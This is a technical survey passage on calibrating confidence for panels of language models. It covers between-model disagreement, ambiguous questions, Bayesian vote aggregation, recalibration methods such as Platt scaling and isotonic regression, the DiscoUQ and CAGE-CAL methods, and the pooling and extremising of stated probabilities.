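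Between-model disagreement was more useful when the tested model was consistent. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and sorted the answers by within-model variation. In the third with the least variation, wrong answers had clearly higher between-model disagreement than right ones. The difference faded as variation increased. It was still clear in the most consistent 5% of cases, where resampling the same model reveals almost nothing. A method such as ModelSwitch, which stops early if the first model gives the same answer every time, would never query another model in these cases.

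The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. On CoQA, the models were right 93% to 97% of the time, so each AUROC depends on only three to seven wrong answers. HotpotQA is better evidence because each model gave 29 to 42 wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the average gain from the total was 0.04 in the main results and 0.12 in a later test with the same number of answers. In that later test, running one model more times also didn't match the benefit of using other models. Twenty answers from one model gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while five answers from five different models gave 0.84 to 0.93.

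The total also helped somewhat in deciding which answers to withhold. When the team kept the 80% of answers with the lowest scores, accuracy on HotpotQA was 69.2% using the total and 66.2% using the within-model part. On TruthfulQA, however, the within-model part did better, with 75.0% accuracy compared with 73.0% for the total.

The team repeated the comparison with larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using the total raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude result is still close to chance, and both models are now old.

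Between-model disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Its AUROC correlated at 0.72 with the overlap in the questions they answered correctly, and at −0.72 with how much could be gained by always picking the right model for each question. When models know different things, one is often right where the others are wrong, so disagreement doesn't show that the tested model is wrong. With so few tasks, the correlations are only suggestive, but they point to a tradeoff. A panel of models that know different things would give arbitration more room to improve accuracy, but would make disagreement a worse guide to whether a particular model is wrong.

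### When every model makes the same mistake

Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training could make all the models fail together, and say they examine this case in detail. But they point to the analysis with the two correlations, which doesn't isolate questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer. It relies on models usually giving different answers when they are all wrong.

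Their closest test replaced the comparison models with copies of the tested model, made by adding random noise to the less important parts of its weights. The copies sometimes improved on the within-model score, but overall they improved on it less than models from other families did. This shows that near-copies are poor comparison models, but not how often models from different families fail together.

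TruthfulQA may be more revealing, since it asks about misconceptions common in human writing, which several models could have learned. None of the three scores did much better than chance on it. The team attributes this to the variety of valid answers. Shared misconceptions are also a plausible explanation, and the published scores can't distinguish between the two.

### When a question has several good answers

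Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that disagreement works as a measure of missing knowledge only because researchers usually test it on questions with one right answer. For example, they contrast asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, where the only right answer is insulin, with asking for a medication for type 2 diabetes, where metformin is one of several good answers.

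They describe the truth as a distribution $p^*$ over the valid answers and compare it with the distribution $p$ of a model's answers:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k\ln p_k = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

When a question has one right answer, the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. If a model's answers are widely spread, the right one can't have a high probability, so the epistemic term must be large. If the answers are concentrated, the epistemic term is usually small, provided the model is seldom confident and wrong. This is why entropy can work well on trivia questions.

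When a question has several valid answers, the entropy of a model's answers is no longer a reliable sign of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model names heat, fuel and oxygen a third of the time each. On a question that asks for any component of the fire triangle, this nearly matches the distribution the team estimated, and the epistemic term is about 0.006. On a question with only one right answer among the three, the same spread gives an epistemic term of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The entropy of the answers is 1.10 in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from entropy alone.

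Using several models doesn't solve the problem. If one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen", they disagree as much as three models can, even though their pooled answers nearly match the estimated distribution.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated $p^*$ for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They counted how often each valid answer appeared in Wikipedia together with the question's keywords, and used another model to check that the passages stated the fact. They then measured how well each score ranked questions by the epistemic term, using a scale interpreted like AUROC.

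| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, one model | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Between-model disagreement, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, some scores ranked worse than chance, so more disagreement went with a better match to the estimated truth.

Disagreement could still predict wrong answers despite these results, because the epistemic term doesn't measure whether an answer is wrong. Asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen*, a model can correctly say Elsa or Anna, and the Wikipedia counts put about two thirds of the probability on Elsa. A model that says Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time is always right, but its epistemic term is 0.88. On a question with only one right answer, a model that is right half the time has a lower term, 0.69. Tomov and colleagues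 acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach such counts even with unlimited data. A panel that has to return one acceptable answer doesn't need to match the counts anyway.

Results are better in studies that measure correctness. On AmbigQA, Hamidieh and colleagues counted a match with any of the listed answers as correct, and the total still had an AUROC of 0.753. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that on ambiguous questions, an answer's frequency across samples was much better calibrated than the model's probability for it. *MAQA* (2024) found that the accuracy of scores in predicting errors fell much less on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on questions with several true answers. Its explanation is that most of the ambiguous questions still call for one answer.

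An unclear question can also produce too little disagreement. If solvers are asked when a bridge opened and all take "opened" to mean the mayor's ceremony rather than the first goods train, they will all give the same year. In tests that included the model Gemma 3 12B, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with several valid answers raised the uncertainty scores of right answers. Scores stayed low on underspecified questions because the model settled on one reading and answered consistently. For some models, asking for a stated confidence revealed the problem better.

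One alternative is to measure ambiguity before any solver answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) generates the plausible readings of a question and estimates uncertainty from those. Answers can hide ambiguity because two readings may have the same answer. For instance, a question about when a railway opened could refer to the first train or the opening ceremony, and both may have been in the same year. The paper reports that this method detects ambiguity better and much more efficiently.

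A separate ambiguity signal can help interpret disagreement. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding one improved error prediction, though the method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compared a model's internal activity on pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, then fine-tuned the model mainly along the directions that separated them. This greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy, but it requires access to the model's weights.

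### A short diagnostic

The following check shows which of the four cases a task mostly falls into. It needs a random sample of at least 100 questions, including ones on which the panel is unanimous.

1. **Check the unanimous answers against a reliable source.** The share that is wrong is the rate of shared errors. Finding none in 60 unanimous answers still leaves room for a true rate of about 5%. If the rate is too high for the intended use, the panel needs a different source of evidence, such as a search or a calculation, because more votes of the same kind won't reveal these errors.

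2. **Judge every answer to the disputed questions.** Have a person mark each answer as acceptable or not, instead of comparing it with a single reference answer. If most of the losing answers are acceptable, the task has several good answers, and disagreement shouldn't lower confidence in the chosen one.

3. **Rewrite the unclear questions and run them again.** Each new version should fix one reading, such as "When did the first goods train cross the bridge?" The AmbigQA set contains such rewrites, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) counts 2,460 specific questions behind 575 ambiguous ones, or about 4.3 each. If the solvers agree on the right answer to each version, the original wording caused the split. Solvers are unlikely to point this out themselves, since the same paper found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification. Do this for some of the unanimous questions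 too, in case the solvers all assumed the same reading.

4. **Supply the missing information.** For the disputed questions that remain, give each solver a passage that contains the relevant facts and keep the solvers separate. If their answers converge on the truth, they lacked knowledge, and disagreement was the right warning. If they still split, they may be misreading the passage or reasoning badly. If they converge on a wrong answer, check the passage before blaming the solvers.

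## Turning votes into a probability of being right

When three of five solvers agree on an answer, its vote share is 0.6, but the chance that it is right may be 0.96, 0.70 or 0.32, depending on how many options the solvers had and whether they reached the answer separately.

### One vote share, three probabilities

Suppose each solver is right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule turns the votes $v_1,\dots,v_n$ into a probability for each answer $j$:

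$$P(j \text{ right}\mid v_1,\dots,v_n)=\frac{\pi_j\prod_i P(v_i\mid j)}{\sum_l \pi_l\prod_i P(v_i\mid l)}.$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the probability of answer $j$ before anyone votes, and $P(v_i\mid j)$ is the chance that solver $i$ votes as it did if $j$ is right. Multiplying these chances assumes *conditional independence*, which means that, given the right answer, one solver's vote carries no information about another's. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining models' answers, calls this a standard assumption in its field.

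With four equally likely options and evenly spread errors, a solver picks each wrong option 10% of the time. If A gets three votes, B and C get one each and D gets none, then

$$P(A)=\frac{(0.7)^3(0.1)^2}{(0.7)^3(0.1)^2+2(0.7)(0.1)^4+(0.1)^5}=\frac{343}{343+7+7+1}=0.96.$$

Each vote multiplies the weight of its option by 7, so three votes count for far more than one.

With two options, the solvers that miss A must all choose B, which they do 30% of the time. A 3–2 vote then gives

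$$P(A)=\frac{(0.7)^3(0.3)^2}{(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+(0.3)^3(0.7)^2}=0.70.$$

The two votes for B cancel two of the votes for A, which leaves the evidence of a single solver.

Now return to four options, but suppose the three solvers that chose A are copies of one another. They supply only one vote between them, so the real split is 1–1–1:

$$P(A)=\frac{(0.7)(0.1)^2}{3(0.7)(0.1)^2+(0.1)^3}=\frac{7}{22}=0.32.$$

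If the three solvers share one answer on a random 10% of questions and vote independently on the rest, the probability of being right falls from 0.96 to 0.70. That much sharing gives an error correlation of only 0.1, whereas the nine models in Kohli's panel averaged 0.39.

The 0.96 also depends on every question being equally hard. With the earlier mix of easier and harder questions (90% and 40% accuracy, still averaging 70%), about 77% of the 3–1–1 splits come from the harder questions, and the leading answer in a 3–1–1 split is right only 70% of the time.

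Unequal priors can matter as much. If "yes" is the right answer to only one question in ten, a 3–2 vote for "yes" has a 21% chance of being right.

Finally, the wrong votes may not spread evenly. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, distinguish questions with one tempting wrong answer from questions on which wrong answers scatter. If a solver gives the right answer with probability $c$ and the tempting one with probability $t$, a unanimous panel of $n$ independent solvers is right with probability

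$$\frac{c^n}{c^n+t^n},$$

ignoring the small chance that everyone agrees on some other wrong answer. Take five solvers that are each right 40% of the time. If the tempting answer attracts 10% of votes, their unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If it attracts 50%, their unanimous answer is right 25% of the time.

The paper's arithmetic tests used fifty runs of an older Llama 3 model, which had to answer without showing any work. As the team raised the number of votes needed for a consensus, the share of consensus answers that were right rose from 61% to 88% on multiplication, but only from 48% to 65% on expressions that mixed several operations.

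### Why vote shares err in both directions

When solvers err independently, the majority's vote share tends to underestimate the probability that the majority is right. If five independent solvers are each 70% accurate on two-option questions, the majority gets 75% of the votes on average but is right 84% of the time. As the panel grows, the majority's vote share approaches 70% and its accuracy approaches 100%.

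*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. As a crowd of independent annotators grows, vote share becomes calibrated only if the annotators are, on average, almost always right. Bayes' rule is calibrated for a crowd of any size if its assumptions about the annotators are true.

In practice, those assumptions often fail. Across 39 sets of human labels, vote share was underconfident, with an average ECE of 12.0%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's pattern of errors from the votes alone and then applies Bayes' rule, was overconfident, with an average ECE of 13.6%. One likely reason is that Dawid–Skene counts correlated votes as independent evidence, though the paper leaves the effect of dependence to later work.

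The evidence on panels of language models is weaker. The paper reports an ECE of 1.5% for vote share in one place and 9.2% in another, and doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, vote share had little miscalibration to correct.

### Recalibrating the vote share

Instead of assuming how solvers make mistakes, we can measure how often the panel is right at each vote share. This is recalibration, and it has five steps:

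1. Run the panel on questions with known answers, using the same models, prompts and voting rule as in real use. Record the vote share $s$ and whether the winning answer was right.
2. Set some of the questions aside for testing.
3. Use the rest to fit a map from vote share to probability.
4. Apply the map to the questions set aside, and compare the probabilities with the observed accuracy for each type of question.
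5. Freeze the map. Fit a new one if the panel or the questions change.

The usual maps for step 3 are binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling. Here is what each would give for invented results from 200 questions:

| Vote share | Questions | Right | Binning | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.69 |
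| 1.0 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

*Binning* groups similar scores and uses each group's observed accuracy as the probability of being right. A panel of five has so few possible vote shares that each can have its own bin.

*Isotonic regression* also uses observed accuracies, but its output never falls as the score rises. In the example, accuracy drops from 0.60 at a vote share of 0.6 to 0.55 at a vote share of 0.8, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined accuracy of 46/80, or 0.575.

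*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}.$$

It sets $A$ and $B$ to the values that make the observed outcomes most likely, here $A=3.56$ and $B=-2.03$. The curve gives a probability of 0.69 at a vote share of 0.8, although only 55% of those answers were right. With forty questions, that 55% is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so it may be low by chance, or the curve may have the wrong shape.

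(Some versions of Platt scaling, such as the one in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025), replace $s$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. That is infinite for a unanimous vote, so the vote share must first be capped just below 1.)

### How much labelled data a map needs

Platt scaling needs the least data of the three because every question helps to fit the same two parameters. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that the number of labelled questions needed for a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for such methods, if some curve of the chosen shape fits well, and as $B/\varepsilon^2$ for binning with $B$ bins. Measuring an accuracy near 70% with a standard error of 5 points takes 84 questions, and binning needs about that many in every bin.

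The same paper introduces *scaling-binning*, which fits a curve, sorts the curve's outputs into equally full bins and replaces each output with its bin's average. The number of questions it needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2+B$. Its remaining error is also easier to measure than a continuous curve's, because sorting a continuous curve's outputs into bins for testing can let errors in opposite directions cancel.

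*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) gives more concrete numbers for Laya, a model that picks from a list of options. Khan and Misri grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options, then compared Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression with *temperature scaling*. Temperature scaling has a single parameter, $T$. It raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. It needed about 10 labelled questions per group. To do comparably well, Platt scaling needed about 20, binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. These figures come from one model on synthetic questions labelled by a language model, so they are better evidence for the order of the methods than for the exact numbers.

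*LProp* (2026), a method for estimating uncertainty in language-model agents, also uses small samples, fitting two-parameter curves on 103 to 123 labelled questions. A reasonable plan for a panel is to start with Platt scaling on about 100 questions and try binning or isotonic regression only with several hundred.

Fitting the map on more questions won't fix it if it combines groups with opposite errors. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five options. Using a single temperature for all questions raised overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, while using separate temperatures lowered the average ECE across the groups from 0.143 to 0.073. A panel that answers both two-option and four-option questions could have the same problem. In the example above, a vote share of 0.6 meant a 0.70 probability of being right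 on two-option questions and 0.96 on four-option questions.

### What a map cannot repair

Recalibration can correct the scale of a confidence score, but it can do little to improve the ranking. Platt scaling with a positive $A$ keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order of a pair. Binning can swap neighbouring groups, as in the table, but it gives every question with the same vote share the same probability.

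Suppose that in half of a panel's 3–1–1 splits the solvers are independent, and in the other half three of them are copies. The leading answer is right 96% of the time when the solvers are independent and 32% of the time when three are copies. A well-fitted map from vote share to probability gives 0.64 in both cases. That estimate is calibrated over all the splits together, but no threshold on it can separate the reliable answers from the unreliable ones, because doing so requires more information than the vote share.

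### Using the reasons for disagreement

Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, gets this information from the solvers' reasoning. Five runs of Qwen3.5-27B, each with a different role such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier, answered 2,750 yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Whenever the runs disagreed, the same model read their reasoning and rated:

- how much evidence the majority and the minority had in common;
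- how much new information the minority introduced;
- how strong the minority's argument was;
- how certain the majority sounded;
- how complex the reasoning was;
- whether the two sides diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion.

Logistic regression then combined these ratings with the vote share to estimate the probability that the majority was right. This is essentially Platt scaling with nine inputs instead of one (three of the nine are for the point of divergence). Another version of DiscoUQ replaces the ratings with distances between embeddings of the solvers' reasoning. The figures below are averages over four sets of questions.

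| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 0.084 | 0.770 |
| Confidence stated by an arbiter | 0.098 | 0.791 |
| DiscoUQ with embedding distances | 0.040 | 0.773 |
| DiscoUQ with ratings of the reasoning | 0.036 | 0.802 |

The drop in ECE from 0.084 to 0.036 isn't a fair measure of what the ratings add. Using cross-validation, Jiang fitted DiscoUQ to labelled questions from the same sets, but didn't fit the vote share or the arbiter's confidence. The version with embedding distances ranked answers barely better than vote share did, yet its ECE was 0.040, so most of the improvement in calibration probably came from fitting to labels. The right baseline would have been Platt scaling on the vote share alone.

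AUROC is a fairer comparison because rescaling the vote share wouldn't have changed its AUROC. DiscoUQ with ratings raised AUROC from 0.647 to 0.706 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and from 0.798 to 0.867 on TruthfulQA. It lowered AUROC from 0.796 to 0.766 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but the solvers answered 96% of those questions correctly, which left few errors to learn from.

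The ratings should matter most when the majority is weak. On the 252 MMLU questions where the largest group had fewer than four of the five votes, DiscoUQ had an AUROC of 0.814, against 0.749 for vote share. But averaged over all four sets, the arbiter did better on such questions, with 0.736 against 0.711 for DiscoUQ. The arbiter could read the full reasoning, but it also chose its own answer, so the two scores don't always refer to the same answers.

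DiscoUQ can't do much about shared errors. The method as described gives every unanimous vote the same default ratings, so it should be unable to tell right unanimous answers from wrong ones. Yet Jiang reports an AUROC of 0.59 on unanimous StrategyQA answers.

Jiang also tried a mixed panel, with three runs of Qwen3.5-27B and two of Llama 3.1 8B:

| AUROC | StrategyQA, one model | StrategyQA, mixed | TruthfulQA, one model | TruthfulQA, mixed |
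|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 0.647 | 0.675 | 0.798 | 0.881 |
| DiscoUQ with ratings | 0.706 | 0.687 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

Vote share predicted correctness better on both sets when the models were mixed, and DiscoUQ's advantage over it fell to 0.012 on StrategyQA and 0.023 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the mixed panel's plain vote share ranked answers better than DiscoUQ did with one model. The paper doesn't give the mixed panel's accuracy, so part of the change may have occurred because the weaker model added errors that are easier to detect.

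When Jiang trained DiscoUQ on three of the sets and tested it on the fourth, its average AUROC was again 0.802. This suggests the ranking carries over to new kinds of questions. The paper reports no ECE for this test, so it doesn't establish that the probabilities do too.

### Modelling how the agreement arose

The copies example calls for a different kind of information: whether the solvers in the majority tend to fail together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, use this in a method called CAGE-CAL. They built a pool of twenty solvers by combining four open models with five prompts, and tested panels from it on five benchmarks under five communication patterns:

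- *independent*: nobody sees another solver's answer;
- *debate*: every solver reads all the first answers and then answers again;
- *chain*: each solver reads the answers of those before it;
- *hub*: one solver reads the answers of all the others;
- *tree*: solvers at each level read two answers from the level below.

On GSM8K with independent solvers, vote share underestimated the probability that the leading answer was right, because wrong votes were scattered over many answers. On TruthfulQA with solvers in a chain, it overestimated that probability because the solvers converged on wrong answers. Nearly a third of the solvers that had been right on their own gave a wrong answer in the chain. Communication probably wasn't the only cause of overconfidence, since independent panels were right on only 20% of the TruthfulQA questions.

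Across the benchmarks, the correlation between two solvers' results was about 18 percentage points higher in a chain than without communication, and about 12 points higher in a debate. It was only about 1 point higher in a hub, because most solvers in a hub never receive another solver's answer.

CAGE-CAL estimates a probability as follows:

1. It runs the same solvers twice, once with communication and once without.
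2. It represents each run as a graph with one point per solver. Each point records the solver's confidence, a compressed embedding of its answer, and whether it supports the leading answer.
3. Links between points show which solvers could read each other's answers and how often they were right or wrong together on the twenty most similar training questions. Further links join groups that share a model, a prompt or an answer.
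4. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers, and subtracts one list from the other to represent the effect of communication.
5. A second network uses both lists and their difference to estimate the probability that the leading answer is right. The training questions have known answers, and the training penalises the Brier error of the estimate.
6. A final recalibration, fitted separately for each benchmark, adjusts the scale.

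The team also fitted the vote share to labelled questions, so its comparison is fairer than DiscoUQ's. The figures below are averages over all five benchmarks and patterns.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 18.0% | 72.8% |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 8.2% | 72.8% |
| Vote share with isotonic regression | 7.7% | 71.7% |
| Vote share with scaling-binning | 7.0% | 72.6% |
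| DiscoUQ, rerun | 7.1% | 73.5% |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6% | 83.6% |

Scaling-binning cut the vote share's calibration error by more than half but left AUROC almost unchanged, as expected. DiscoUQ was hardly better than the recalibrated vote share. Huang and colleagues say their version of DiscoUQ uses a small set of disagreement summaries, so it may be weaker than the original.

CAGE-CAL reduced ECE only slightly further, but it ranked answers much better. About three quarters of its AUROC gain over vote share came from two benchmarks. AUROC rose from 66% to 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task, and from 62% to 78% on MMLU-Pro. It rose by only 1 point on GSM8K.

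It is less clear that the gain comes from modelling communication. A network given only the run with communication had an AUROC of 81.3%, and adding the independent run raised this by 0.6 points. The answer embeddings may reveal which task a question belongs to, and therefore how hard it is, which could be especially useful on a benchmark that mixes 23 kinds of task. The published experiments don't test the network without these embeddings.

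The team also trained CAGE-CAL on four communication patterns and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each pattern had been left out of training once. Average ECE rose only from 5.6% to 6.6%, and AUROC fell from 83.6% to 82.2%. DiscoUQ's AUROC also fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.3%, but its ECE more than doubled, from 7.1% to 15.8%. A score can therefore rank answers almost as well in a new setting even when its probabilities no longer match accuracy.

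This is good evidence that CAGE-CAL can handle a new communication pattern, but the models and benchmarks were the same as in training. CAGE-CAL takes the benchmark's name as an input and used 300 training and 100 validation questions from each benchmark, so a new subject would need its own labelled questions.

### Choosing a communication pattern

Probabilities that are comparable across patterns can also help choose the final answer. In a procedure called CAGE-SELECT, the panel answers each question under all five patterns, and the system keeps the answer with the highest CAGE-CAL probability.

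| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of the five patterns' answers | 63.0% |
| Highest vote share | 65.0% |
| Best single pattern for each benchmark | 65.2% |
| CAGE-SELECT | 67.2% |
| Always choosing a pattern with the right answer, if one exists | 73.4% |

Choosing by vote share did no better than the best single pattern for each benchmark, because a pattern that makes solvers agree more gets a higher vote share whether or not its answers are better. CAGE-SELECT added about 2 points, or roughly thirty more right answers over 1,479 test cases. Nearly all of these came from BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K, the best single pattern did just as well at about a fifth of the cost.

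## Combining probabilities stated by several solvers

A vote records which answer a solver prefers, but not how strongly. If the solvers also state probabilities, a formula can combine them into one. This is called *pooling*, and the simplest formula is an average.

An average makes sense only if all the probabilities refer to the same claim. Suppose one solver gives a probability of 0.8 that a bridge opened in 1874, and another gives 0.7 for 1881. The average for 1874 needs the second solver's probability for 1874, which could be anything from 0 to 0.3, so each solver has to state a probability for every candidate answer. Below, $p_i$ is solver $i$'s probability that a particular claim is true, and $Y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

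### What averaging guarantees

Give the solvers weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and let $m=\sum_i w_ip_i$ be the weighted average. Then

$$(m-Y)^2=\sum_i w_i(p_i-Y)^2-\sum_i w_i(p_i-m)^2.$$

We can derive this by writing $p_i-Y$ as $(p_i-m)+(m-Y)$, squaring it, and taking the weighted average over the solvers. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from $m$ add up to zero. The squared error of the average is therefore the average squared error minus the *spread* of the solvers.

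For example, three solvers give a claim probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the claim is true, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the spread (variance) of the three forecasts. It would be the same if the claim were false, so one can compute the gain from averaging before knowing the answer.

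The averaged probability always has a lower Brier score than the mean of the solvers' individual scores, unless all the solvers agree. It need not score better than the best solver. In the example, the solver that said 0.9 had an error of only 0.01. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) describes a similar split for other convex measures of error, with a different term in place of the spread.

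This guarantee doesn't cover calibration. The Brier score depends on resolution as well as calibration, so an average can have a better Brier score than its members and still be worse calibrated.

### Why calibrated solvers give an underconfident average

If a solver is calibrated, the differences $Y-p_i$ average to zero at each stated probability, so $E[p_i(Y-p_i)]=0$, where $E$ is the average over all claims. Likewise, if the average forecast $m$ is calibrated, then $E[m(Y-m)]=0$.

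To check, expand the expression for $m$:

$$E[m(Y-m)]=\sum_i w_iE[p_iY]-E[m^2].$$

The expected spread is $D=\sum_i w_iE[p_i^2]-E[m^2]$. Substituting it gives

$$E[m(Y-m)]=\sum_i w_iE[p_i(Y-p_i)]+D.$$

If every solver is calibrated, the first term on the right is zero and only $D$ remains. It is positive if the solvers sometimes differ, so their average can't be calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved this in 2010.

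The sign of $D$ also gives the direction of the error. Calibrated solvers all have the same mean forecast, the base rate, so $m$ has that mean too. A positive $E[m(Y-m)]$ then means that the average is underconfident, because claims with a high $m$ tend to be true more often than $m$ implies and claims with a low $m$ less often. A straight line fitted to the outcomes as a function of $m$ has slope $1+D/\mathrm{Var}(m)$, where calibration would require a slope of 1.

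The average is calibrated only if the first term equals $-D$. If the forecasts match the base rate overall, a negative first term means the solvers are overconfident. Averaging therefore improves calibration when the solvers are overconfident by about as much as they disagree.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because errors at different probabilities can cancel. Suppose half the averages are 0.8 and half are 0.4. If 70% of the claims in the first group and 60% in the second are true, then $0.8\times(-0.1)+0.4\times0.2=0$, so the condition holds even though both probabilities are wrong.

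### Two signals

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and each of two solvers finds one piece of evidence, or *signal*, that points the right way 80% of the time. Each solver says 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated. If the signals are independent given the truth, and both solvers say 0.8, the claim is true with probability

$$\frac{0.5(0.8)^2}{0.5(0.8)^2+0.5(0.2)^2}=0.94.$$

The average is only 0.8, because averaging treats the second signal as a repeat of the first. The average would be correct if both solvers had read the same newspaper report.

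The result for independent signals matches the theorem. The solvers disagree on 32% of claims, so $D$ is 0.0288, and the variance of $m$ is 0.0612. The slope is therefore 1.47, which moves an average of 0.8 to 0.94, from 0.3 above the prior to 0.44 above it.

Moving a pooled probability away from 0.5 to correct underconfidence is *extremising*. Forecasters often do this with log-odds:

$$\hat p=\sigma\Bigl(a\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{logit}(p_i)\Bigr),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

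With $a=1$, this is a plain average of the log-odds. A larger $a$ extremises the average, moving the combined probability further from 0.5. In the two-signal example, each solver gives odds of 4 to 1, and setting $a=2$ squares them to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

The right coefficient falls quickly when the solvers share evidence. In the table, both solvers have stated a probability of 0.8. They have the same signal on a randomly chosen fraction of questions and independent signals on the rest.

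| Questions with the same signal | Probability the claim is true | Right value of $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In this model, the share of questions with the same signal equals the error correlation. Two solvers with a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's nine-model panel, would need a coefficient of about 1.4. Assuming independence and using 2 would turn underconfidence into overconfidence.

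Log-odds pooling also gives more weight to a solver that is nearly certain. If one solver has no evidence and stays at the prior of 0.5, while the other has evidence that justifies 0.9, the right answer is 0.9. A plain average gives 0.70, and the log-odds average gives 0.75. The extra weight can be harmful if the near-certain solver is wrong. If four solvers give 0.9 and one gives 0.001, the plain average is 0.72 and the log-odds average is 0.59. If the fifth solver gives exactly 0, the log-odds average is 0 regardless of the others, so systems that use this method need to cap extreme probabilities first.

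### Which way to extremise

The usual formula moves a forecast away from 0.5, but the evidence may point the other way. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two solvers, with independent evidence, each say 0.3. Both have found evidence *for* the claim. With $a=2$ the usual formula gives 0.16. Combining the evidence correctly requires counting the prior $\pi$ only once:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\hat p)=\mathrm{logit}(\pi)+\sum_i\bigl[\mathrm{logit}(p_i)-\mathrm{logit}(\pi)\bigr].$$

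This gives 0.62.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) also recommends pushing the average away from the prior, and gives an example that needs a milder correction. A coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each of two experts sees a different toss. An expert who sees heads estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If both see heads, the correct estimate is 3/4. Treating their evidence as independent would give 4/5, which is too high. Each toss helps predict the next only by revealing something about the coin's bias, so the second toss partly repeats the information in the first.

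Research on human forecasters also supports extremising less when forecasters share more information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that extremising has generally improved averaged forecasts, but that teams of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, often need little or none. Team members share what they know, so their average already reflects most of it. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) draws the same contrast between close collaborators and forecasters with widely different sources. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives a mathematical model in which the best amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

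A panel of language models may need strong extremising if its members search separate archives, but none if they all read the same search results or each other's answers in a debate. A coefficient that suits people working separately is therefore a poor default for such a panel. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, also advises caution about extremising because choosing a coefficient adds a free parameter. Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that extremising worked best on a set of geopolitical questions, but the best coefficient for one set of questions may not suit another.

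### Noise and missing information

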